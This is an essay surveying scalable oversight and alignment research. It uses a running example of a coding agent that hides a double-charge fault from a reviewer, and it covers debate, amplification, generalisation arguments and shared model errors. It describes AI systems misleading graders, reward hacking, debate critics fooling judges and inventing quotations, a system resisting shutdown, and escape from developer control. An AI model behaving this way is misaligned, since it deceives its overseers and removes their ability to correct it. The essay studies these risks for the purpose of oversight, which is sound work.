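Flawed automatic graders probably explain more of these errors than human reviewers' blind spots do. Developers train coding agents largely with tests and with other models as judges, so an agent may have learned to satisfy only automatic graders. This training also favours errors that the grader misses, but those errors may be obvious to people. Anyone who looked at the coding agent's activity could have seen that it had opened 11 files, not 80. Once developers notice that kind of failure, they can fix the grader more easily than they could fix an expert's blind spot.

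Human and automated graders can miss the same errors, though. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from two simple tests and agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Training then produced wrong programs that passed the tests and that people also accepted as correct.

Cost is another influence. Nolan quotes Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, who says that human graders tended to prefer long answers because they looked thorough, and that models learned to write at length. Long answers are expensive, so developers then encouraged brevity, and models that learned this too well did less than people had asked. Learning to write long answers is an example of training on approval, but the later push for brevity was mostly about saving money.

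Limited ability and poor automatic grading are enough to explain many of the cases of overselling seen so far. The evidence that training on human approval in particular has taught deployed models to hide their errors is thin. It consists mainly of a sound theoretical argument, one disputed experiment and observations that also fit other causes.

### How much people can still review

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models fairly well aligned and thinks people can still understand what they do by reviewing it directly. Some records of their work are so long that help from another model is useful, but he attributes this to the amount of work, not to any of it being beyond human understanding. When people can establish what happened, they can find a problem, change the training and check again.

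Hubinger expects developers to lose the ability to correct their mistakes by trial and error once AI systems are more capable than their overseers, because such systems could do things too complex for overseers to follow, with problems too subtle for them to catch. He also points out that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to detect, so success in removing it is little evidence that developers could remove misaligned behaviour that is harder to detect.

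His judgement dates from November 2025, and models have advanced a lot since. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, documented in Sutherland's verification files, is already too long for anyone to read in a reasonable time, although machines could check it. For most everyday work, he may still be right that a careful person with enough time could find the errors.

Greenblatt's experience is compatible with this. He was able to discover that the work was worse than it looked, but only after the model had already made a good impression. Similarly, a team with a month might find the double charge that the engineer misses in two days. If her approval goes into the training data, the agent is still rewarded for the fault.

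## Relying on good behaviour to carry over from work people can check

Training on the engineer's approval could reward a hidden double charge, so the developers might leave her verdict on the payment system out of the training data. They would train the agent only on patches she can judge reliably, and count on what it learns to carry over to work she can't. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from safety research. A model trained to predict the results of alignment experiments, which researchers can check by running them, might also become good at predicting whether another model will scheme once deployed. If developers knew how far such training carries over, they would not need to evaluate the harder task.

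Every developer relies to some extent on good behaviour carrying over from work people can check. OpenAI argued in 2026 that the uses of AI are becoming too varied for anyone to train a model on each situation it will meet, so good behaviour has to generalise. It also points to research in which models that learned a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, went on to misbehave more widely. Tendencies learned in one setting can therefore spread to many others, but researchers disagree about whether good values spread as far as abilities do.

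### Whether abilities outrun values

Nate Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI system's competence carries over to new work more readily than its good behaviour does. Many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons have a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic do. Systems can therefore become competent from many starting points, which is why Soares calls competence an "attractor well". But competence doesn't determine which goals a system pursues, and nothing comparable pulls it towards the goals its developers want.

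Yudkowsky makes the same point by saying that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at wrong goals. If the coding agent is mistaken about how a database orders two payments, its program will sooner or later behave unexpectedly, and the agent can correct the belief. If the agent cares about the reviewer's approval instead of the client's payments, no program crashes as a result, so the agent isn't prompted to correct the goal.

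Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and this gave humans hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not make having descendants their goal, and they invented condoms. They became capable enough to land on the Moon, but their motives did not come to match what selection had favoured.

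He also expects growing competence to undo some of what a system learned in training. For example, a team might train a system to let its operators switch it off, but once the system pursues almost any goal effectively, it has a reason to avoid this. Good answers to moral questions would not reassure him either, because a system can learn to give them as it learns to answer any other question. He concedes that people have already seen most of the advance warning he expects, so those it has not persuaded will probably stay unpersuaded until it is too late.

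Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite. Reward models are often a small addition to a large network, sometimes a single layer, which suggests that judging outcomes is easy for a network that already understands the situation. Language models have read a great deal about human values, and Millidge thinks their ethical judgements are not obviously worse than people's. Judging is also generally easier than doing, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. On this view, a model learns values early and with little extra training, and can still apply them as it becomes more capable.

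Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the analogy between human evolution and AI training. A human brain makes perhaps 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once culture preserved even a ten-thousandth of what people learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. Pope argues that this explains the sudden growth in human abilities, and that AI developers have no comparable loss to eliminate. He also argues that ancient and modern people are separate training runs, because each person learns afresh from birth. Comparing them therefore reveals little about how one trained system behaves when its situation changes.

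Pope argues that alignment methods have mostly survived advances in ability. He lists eight methods and eleven technical advances, and expects no catastrophic interference between any pair, though he recommends measuring it. He is more worried about AI systems that keep refining their own training data, because the feedback could move their values away from human ones. In his reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit calls part of Pope's history misleading.

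Pope's objection weakens the analogy with evolution, but Soares's argument about feedback doesn't depend on that analogy. Millidge argues convincingly that a model can recognise a good outcome, but this doesn't settle whether the model will act on what it recognises. An agent following the reviewer rule may understand that the client would hate a double charge without that affecting what it does. Millidge accepts that he doesn't fully understand how developers would instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error, and that an agent optimising directly against a reward model could find its flaws.

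### How closely people follow along

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. Science advances because people generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on them. A system that did all this alone would keep creating options nobody had considered, and so keep changing its own situation, as the tree-chopping agent did.

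If people take part in each step, they can say what they think of each new option, and the optimistic argument works. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. But if the system works alone for a long time, its values have to stay intact through repeated changes in how it understands the world, and Byrnes leans towards pessimism about that.

In January 2025 Byrnes thought that public models could not yet do all this on their own to any significant degree. Alpöge's 2026 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, made with AI, is a reason to revisit that judgement, at least for mathematics. But mathematics has proof checkers such as Lean to do the selecting, and Byrnes is concerned with fields that have no equivalent, such as law, business and moral philosophy.

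He also replaces the evolutionary analogy with one about a designer called Ev. She builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them sensible drives for food, safety and company, and tests them in the Africa of that time. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. This analogy avoids some of Pope's objections because Ev chooses the drives on purpose, as developers choose a reward. A commenter replied that models get a far more detailed specification than Ev's humans did, including case law, philosophy and millions of anecdotes with other people's reactions to them.

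In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a dilemma that applies to the coding agent. He considers a future kind of AI in which one process learns how the world works and another shapes what the system wants. If the shaping continues indefinitely, the system's desires fit the reward ever more closely, including its mistakes, which the system learns to exploit. If the shaping stops, the desires depend on what the system happened to learn first and on concepts, such as "helpful", that may not apply to new cases.

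Leaving the payment system out of training is a way of stopping early. The agent no longer learns to exploit the engineer's blind spots from her verdict on that system, but it has to work out for itself how to interpret "what the client wants" for a design unlike any it has seen.

Stopping early would be enough if training reached the intended goal before the flawed version, but Byrnes doubts that it does. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes, and he expects a system to learn the second before the first, because people are visibly annoyed when they catch it misleading them.

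Byrnes also suspects that people overestimate how well concepts like "human flourishing" extend to strange new situations. When people judge such a situation, they consult their own sense of what is good, so the concept seems to apply easily. An AI system may have only the associations it has learned. Asking a language model about a science-fiction scenario is a poor test of this, because its training text is full of science fiction and readers' reactions to it. One commenter objected that people also learn much of their morality from culture, since most people who lived among slaves saw nothing wrong with slavery. If so, a model that learns from culture may be more like people than Byrnes thinks.

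### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Experiments can at least measure how far correct answers carry over. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave language models easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. (In the weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, the labels themselves contained errors.) The questions covered school science, college-level science and mathematics, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. Hase and colleagues compared each model with a copy that had no examples and a copy that had hard ones:

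SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

SGR stands for "supervision gap recovered", and each term in its formula is accuracy on the hard questions. If a model scores 50% without examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones (invented numbers), its SGR is 80%. A high SGR therefore means that hard examples would have helped the model little more than easy ones did, though the model may still often be wrong.

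The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, although the models saw only about ten examples in a prompt or trained on 160. This held for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Easy examples could even work better than hard ones if the hard ones were mislabelled more often, for instance when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions widened. On college-level questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

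Hase and colleagues think the easy examples brought out knowledge the models already had instead of teaching them new skills. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before. The models are also old now, so the study matters mainly for its design.

Later work is less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, using a statistical method that infers a question's difficulty from which models get it right. Training on one level helped less the further the tested level was from it, whether harder or easier. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that small models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters did as well when trained with reinforcement learning on only the easier problems as on the full set. This gives little support to Hase and colleagues, because the hardest problems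 were beyond what these models could learn, so leaving them out made no difference.

These studies also use "hard" in different ways. In the 2025 and 2026 papers, it in effect means hard for the model. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and found that their measures often classed different questions as hard. A question about an obscure fact can be hard for most people but easy for a model that has read the answer.

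The payment system is hard in another sense, because the engineer can't tell a good one from a bad one. None of these experiments covers work that people can't judge, since somebody had to know the answers to score the tests. On a college physics question, an agent that says what an expert would believe gets the same mark as an agent that says what it has most reason to think true. The results do count against the worry that a model trained on a schoolteacher's answers would answer physics questions as a schoolteacher might.

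For norms, a better test would be to train models on easy moral cases and see how they judge hard ones. The nearest experiments seem to use new cases rather than harder ones. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models to reason according to a chosen ethical theory, using 680 ambiguous scenarios. On scenarios kept out of training, a normalised score for agreement with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. The score measures whether a model applies a theory consistently, which it can do while reaching conclusions that most people would reject.

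Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, are more pessimistic. The moral meaning of a remark often depends on context and on what the speaker leaves unsaid, but they find that models improve at moral reasoning in much the same way as they improve at tasks about word meanings. They conclude that this mismatch severely limits how well current training generalises in moral reasoning.

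### Training on a wider range of cases

If behaviour carries over less well as the gap grows, developers can try to make the gap smaller. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the idea with a network trained to recognise forks with three and five tines. The network will probably recognise a fork with four tines. It is less likely to recognise one with six, and less likely still to recognise a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table. How well it does depends on how far the new example is from the training data, and in which direction.

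Developers would start by listing the ways an AI agent's future situations might differ from its current ones. They would then generate scenarios that vary in those ways and decide on the right response to each. In one suggested scenario, a user argues that the agent must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the agent realises it could steer the people around it towards a world they would like better. Developers would also vary details that should make no difference, such as wording and length, so that the agent doesn't come to depend on them. Finally, they would hold back some combinations of these variations for testing.

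The coding agent could train on larger systems, tighter deadlines and modules that it believes nobody will review. These scenarios might make up only a small part of its training, so the added cost could be modest. The method fails on any dimension that nobody thought to vary. It also requires developers to know the right answers, so teaching the agent not to escape their control is easier than teaching it which of two novel payment designs is sound.

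Training an agent on scenarios can also backfire. If most of its training rewards one goal but a few scenarios describe it as having another, an agent that reasons well may conclude that the scenarios are wrong about it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises another risk, that agents trained on depictions of misaligned AI may come to behave like those systems. To avoid this, scenarios about temptation would have to show the agent resisting it.

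### Keeping several goals in play

When several goals fit its training, an agent could also keep them all as candidates. It would score each option under every goal and go ahead only where the scores agree. Otherwise it would ask someone, or choose an option that doesn't score terribly under any of the goals. Millidge recommends a version of this caution, which is to assume that anything of uncertain value is bad.

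Suppose the coding agent's training fits two goals equally well. One is to put accuracy first, and the other is to put speed first and refund the occasional double charge later. The scores are invented.

| Design | Accuracy first | Speed first |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, without a duplicate check | −20 | 10 |
| Slower, with a duplicate check | 7 | 6 |
| No new system | 0 | 0 |

If the agent thinks speed-first is 90% likely and weights the scores accordingly, the fast design averages 7 and the slower one 6.1, so it builds the fast one. If it compares worst cases, it builds the slower one, whose lowest score is 6. If it asks, the client can probably answer, because anyone can say whether they would accept double charges in exchange for speed, even though the engineer may be unable to find a double charge in 60,000 lines. When the possible goals favour different designs, the agent can therefore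 ask about a trade-off people can judge, even if they can't assess the designs themselves, provided it describes the choice fairly.

This fails if the right goal isn't on the list, or if every goal on the list shares the same mistake, because the agent then sees no disagreement and goes ahead. A longer list reduces that risk but makes the agent overcautious. If the list included one more goal under which the slower design scores −5, perhaps because customers abandon slow checkouts, the worst-case rule would have the agent build nothing. Asking questions also takes up the engineer's time. If the agent asked about 1% of its lines, the engineer would have to answer 600 questions in two days. Byrnes worries that an agent this cautious would lose out to less cautious ones. Developers would also first have to find a way to build an explicit list of goals, because current training produces a network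 without one.

### Letting people do the generalising

In both of those methods, the network still extends what it learned to the new case. In imitative generalisation, an idea that goes back to Paul Christiano, people take that step instead. The network supplies knowledge in a form they can read, and they use it to judge the new case.

The coding agent's developers might begin with old payment systems whose faults have since come to light. Call each system x and its record y, which says whether it double-charged anyone. A model then searches for a set of notes, z, that gives the highest value of

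log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the old systems. P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before looking at the records. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who relies on the notes would give to what actually happened. Good notes are therefore believable and make people good at predicting known faults. Engineers then use the best notes to judge new systems, and the developers train the agent on those verdicts.

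Suppose two sets of notes fit the old records equally well. One contains an explanation, that two payments can both pass a check before the system records either. The other contains a coincidence, that the faulty systems were all finished on a Friday. A network trained directly on the records might learn either pattern. If people find the explanation 1,000 times as plausible as the coincidence, it is favoured by that factor, and they would know not to rely on the day of the week for the next system.

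The notes are the weak point. A network's knowledge might fill more pages than anyone could read, and some of it may be impossible to put into words, as Christiano and colleagues argued about latent knowledge. Developers could have other models read the notes and advise the engineers, but then they would have to trust those models. The search also favours notes that people find plausible, which can include notes that are persuasive but wrong. The old records give some protection, because misleading notes should produce bad predictions, but those records cover only the kinds of fault that somebody has already found.

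### Checking that it carried over

Even if the developers do all this, somebody still has to judge the payment system the agent delivers to confirm that its good behaviour carried over. But the strategy was meant for work that nobody can judge. Bowkis and colleagues say that a training task chosen in this way is no better than the evaluations used to validate it. They add that a good record on writing, which models already do well, doesn't help, because people can give reliable feedback on writing. Hase and colleagues faced the same limit because they could use only questions that people had already answered reliably.

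An agent that follows the reviewer rule changes its behaviour where the reviewer can no longer check its work. Developers would miss this change if they extrapolated from how behaviour varies over the range they can check, because their measurements end where the change begins.

A theory of generalisation might do better. Astronomers can say how hot the centre of the Sun is without going there, because they have tested the physics elsewhere. A theory might similarly let researchers predict an agent's goal from its training, as Brown and Young did for agents in mazes. If its predictions kept proving correct for many kinds of system, developers would have some reason to trust what it predicts about the payment system. They would have much less reason if every test came from work that the agent's evaluator could check, because those tests would not show whether the theory still holds for work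 the evaluator can't check.

Experiments can include that change if experts know answers that the supervisors don't. Engineers with two days per system could train an agent on their verdicts. A separate team, which had planted faults or spent a month looking for them, would keep its findings secret and then score the agent on systems the engineers had been unable to judge. Using people as supervisors corrects a weakness of using small models in their place, because a language model has had every chance to learn the mistakes people make. Repeating the experiment with students, engineers and specialists as supervisors would show whether the agent behaves worse as the experts' advantage grows.

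If the team found no bad behaviour in 300 such systems, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1% for systems of that kind. This removes the circularity for work that the experts can check but the supervisors can't. Some of the remaining work can be checked later by its results. For example, the agent can state in advance whether its system will ever charge a customer twice, and people can test that claim against a year of payment records. This doesn't help with failures that would be unacceptable even once.

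For questions that nobody can answer in time, developers would have to rely on a theory that had passed tests like these, and assume that an agent behaves the same way beyond the experts' knowledge as it did beyond the engineers'. This assumes less than trusting a record of approved patches does, but the assumption would be false for an agent that simulates experts, even though that agent would pass every one of those tests.

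## Extending what people can assess

The other strategy is to enable people to assess more of the agent's work. If the engineer could reliably find double charges, an agent could win her approval for the payment system only by preventing them, so the reviewer rule and the client rule would lead to the same design on that point. Scalable oversight methods try to achieve this by giving people help, usually from AI, that improves as the agents improve.

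### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI agents to debate each other. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question or a planned action, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, and each trains by debating copies of itself.

In a round about the payment system, one agent, the proposer, might claim that the system never charges a customer twice, because it looks up each payment's number first and refuses any number already on record. The other agent, the critic, replies that two copies of a payment arriving in the same millisecond can both pass this check. It points to nine lines that charge the card before recording the number, and supplies a test that sends two copies at once. The proposer answers that the database refuses duplicate records. The engineer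 reads the nine lines and sees that the database refuses the duplicate only after the second charge. She runs the test, which charges the customer twice, and decides for the critic.

She had to read only nine of the 60,000 lines. Her verdict was right because the critic knew about the fault and tried to win, the dispute narrowed to a point she could check, and the proposer had no false answer as convincing as the truth. If the system had been sound, she would also have needed to recognize any fault the critic invented as false. Debate therefore assumes that refuting a lie is easier than making one convincing.

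Some versions of debate let an agent question an earlier copy of its opponent. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes this as cross-examination. The earlier copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answers to fit what was said later.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge's work can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example as its square. If she judges answers directly, she can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough for her to check. If two agents argue perfectly in front of her, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class. PSPACE includes questions such as who wins a board game of limited length.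 The claim that White wins means that White has a good reply to every possible move by Black. Nobody could list all those moves, but a critic who disagrees only has to pick one, and the debate follows that line of play to the end.

In the original proposal, the honest agent might have needed an exponential number of steps to make its case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest agent that uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 2,500 steps (50²) instead of about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰). These results assume that the judge makes no mistakes in the steps she checks.

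### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes iterated amplification as automating and amplifying a baseline of human judgement, and relates it to "factored cognition", in which a person splits a difficult task into manageable subtasks. The engineer could divide the payment system into 600 parts of 100 lines, have copies of an assistant review one part each, and combine their answers into a verdict. Developers would then train a new assistant to reach such verdicts by itself. The engineer could give the new assistant larger parts, and the cycle would repeat. She would see her questions and the assistants' answers without ever seeing the whole system.

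Her verdict is right only if the answers are right and the division into parts doesn't hide the fault. If each of the 600 answers independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, there is only about a 55% chance that they all are. The division could hide the fault if the lookup, the charge and the record are in three different parts, each of which is fine by itself. Checking every pair of parts would take 179,700 comparisons and could still miss a fault that involves three.

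Reward models are models that have learned to predict human preferences. In recursive reward modelling, they give feedback to other models (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*), and successively better reward models help to train more powerful systems. People might first train one assistant to write tests and another to explain code, because they can judge both kinds of work. An engineer would then judge a whole module by looking at it alongside the assistants' reports. Her verdicts would train an agent that builds modules and can later help her judge entire systems. This works only if, at every stage, the assistants' help is easier to judge than the work itself. It also fails if an assistant has learned to write reports that convince her whether or not they are accurate.

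### Experiments with human judges

Experiments on assisted judgement usually ask non-experts questions to which the researchers know the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. In the basic debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, in three turns each of up to 100 words.

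Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate's advantage is less impressive than the rise suggests, because the debate group started ten points below the single-adviser group and ended only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

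*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 68 people judging claims about COVID-19. Half of them were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence also rose more with the single adviser than with debate.

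An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to outperform, though. Recchia and colleagues tested a harder case, using GPT-4, which chose its own answers and was right 75% of the time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The participants read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. A small group of ten people who saw no AI answer also scored 73%, so no group did better on average than it would have by accepting GPT-4's answers.

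The research did make participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. The engineer could make the same mistake by confirming 20 statements about the payment system and concluding that the 21st is true too. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classifying news articles were also more confident with AI help, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI's classification was completely wrong, their agreement with the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%.

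*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that the kind of help people get from AI matters. People and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and a typical person 75.1%, but people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Passing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing these people the search results and evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. When they also saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. As people became more practised, even the evidence stopped helping, and some of the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

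### AI judges and trained debaters

Developers will probably want AI models to judge most of these debates, since people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising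 them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If this carries over to people, the engineer benefits from one good objection and from running the critic's test.

These experiments used debate only to judge finished answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside it kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers can't tell when to stop training on tasks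 without known answers.

However, the critics did not learn to help the judge honestly. In early trials, they won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit their word count. In the main experiment, critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training they rarely did. Kenton and colleagues think such training will by default teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

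### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes stronger than its overseer. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating at the game and E_H is the other model's. If the overseer is 400 points behind, it wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating at a particular game stays flat until it has enough general ability to play, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once it plays as well as possible. What matters is how steeply each side's rating rises.

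The four games were debate, finding a fault that another model had hidden in a program, the party game Mafia, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer's control. In debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters didn't make the judge's task harder. In the program game, greater general ability was more helpful to the model hiding the fault than to the overseer. This was because stronger models more often produced a program that worked as the game required, not because they hid faults better.

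Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if people built it up in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, and five steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 59% of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden fault and 9.4% for the escape. All four chances fell as the gap grew. The figure for debate was much higher largely because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

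All the players were AI models, so we can infer little from these figures about an engineer's chances. Recchia and colleagues add that the debated questions never got harder. The better judges may have known more of the answers without being any better at evaluating arguments.

A critic can help a judge assess an agent that knows more than the judge, but Elasky and colleagues found that the critic is useful only when it also knows more than the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, it became easier to fool, and critics began to invent quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the standard judge. More debate can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge, but nobody has shown how much.

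### Machine-checked mathematics

The clearest success is in mathematics. Nobody could read a proof millions of lines long, but people can accept one that the proof checker Lean has verified if they trust Lean and confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean.

People still have to read the formal statement carefully. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, but the simplest formula for this function works only in a region where it is never zero. If the formal definition covered only that region, Lean might certify a trivial theorem that looked similar. An expert can catch such a mistake by reading the definitions, however long the proof is. Checking the proof doesn't get harder when its author is cleverer than any human, and rhetoric can't influence the result. People can therefore assess a solution to this problem even though they had failed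 to solve it for over a century.

Some of this transfers to software. The engineer could write down the requirement that no payment number leads to more than one charge, and ask the agent for a proof. She would then have to check that statement and the proof's assumptions about the database and the card network, instead of 60,000 lines of code. But a proof covers only the requirements that somebody has written down. If a shopper presses the button twice, the shop might send two payment numbers, and the proof would not show whether the shopper wanted one purchase or two. Most hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks have no formal criteria, so Lean has nothing to check the work against.

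### Subtasks that still need judgement

In work of that kind, dividing a question into parts leaves some parts that nobody can check mechanically. If the payment system refunds loyal customers faster, assistants can calculate who waits longer and by how much, but somebody still has to decide whether the difference is fair.

People's judgement is also easy to influence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a common bias, such as a preference for longer answers. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. They kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI model, so unselected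 ones might have a smaller effect. The order of speakers made a larger difference. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

Defenders of debate reply that judges can improve and don't have to be perfect. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges consider the evidence before deciding. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although that doesn't prove that a checklist would help. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline an argument that an AI research agent is safe to use inside a company even if it makes some mistakes. The argument needs four claims to hold: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it stays about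 as honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The last claim is easier to meet when an error means a wrong refund than when it means releasing a dangerous system.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the idea of correcting for what the judge believes, which Lang and colleagues had tried with log files. It represents a piece of work by how strongly it shows each feature the judge cares about. Her verdict is the sum of the features she believes are there, weighted by how much she values them. If she approves the payment system because she believes it charges everyone once, her approval is evidence that she values single charges, even though the system doesn't charge everyone once. Developers could then reward systems that do. The approach is still theoretical, and developers would need a good model of her beliefs and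 some other way to find out which features a system actually has.

### Errors that the assisting models share

A critic can't report a fault that it doesn't recognise either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim:

F = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%.

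Using models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models. They read each model's verdicts from its internal activity in two ways. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared errors may also increase with ability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models.

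One reply is that debate rewards a model for finding errors that an ordinary assistant would let pass. Kenton and colleagues' results support this, since a critic helped in their experiments only if it was trained together with the solver. But that reward doesn't help a critic find the double charge if the critic lacks the concept of such a fault.

The engineer can also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the system always records a payment before charging" and "the system sometimes charges first". If both models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about one of them. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are the cases most likely to mislead the engineer.

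### Evidence with a common source

As with ten safety studies that rest on one assumption, many answers from similar models can provide little more evidence than one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models in forecasting 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is worth about

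n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. The three models are therefore worth about 1.2, while three people would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

All 600 reports on the payment system may be wrong if every assistant mistakenly assumes that the card network ignores repeated requests. The argument by Buhl and colleagues allows for occasional errors, but that helps little when the same error affects every report.

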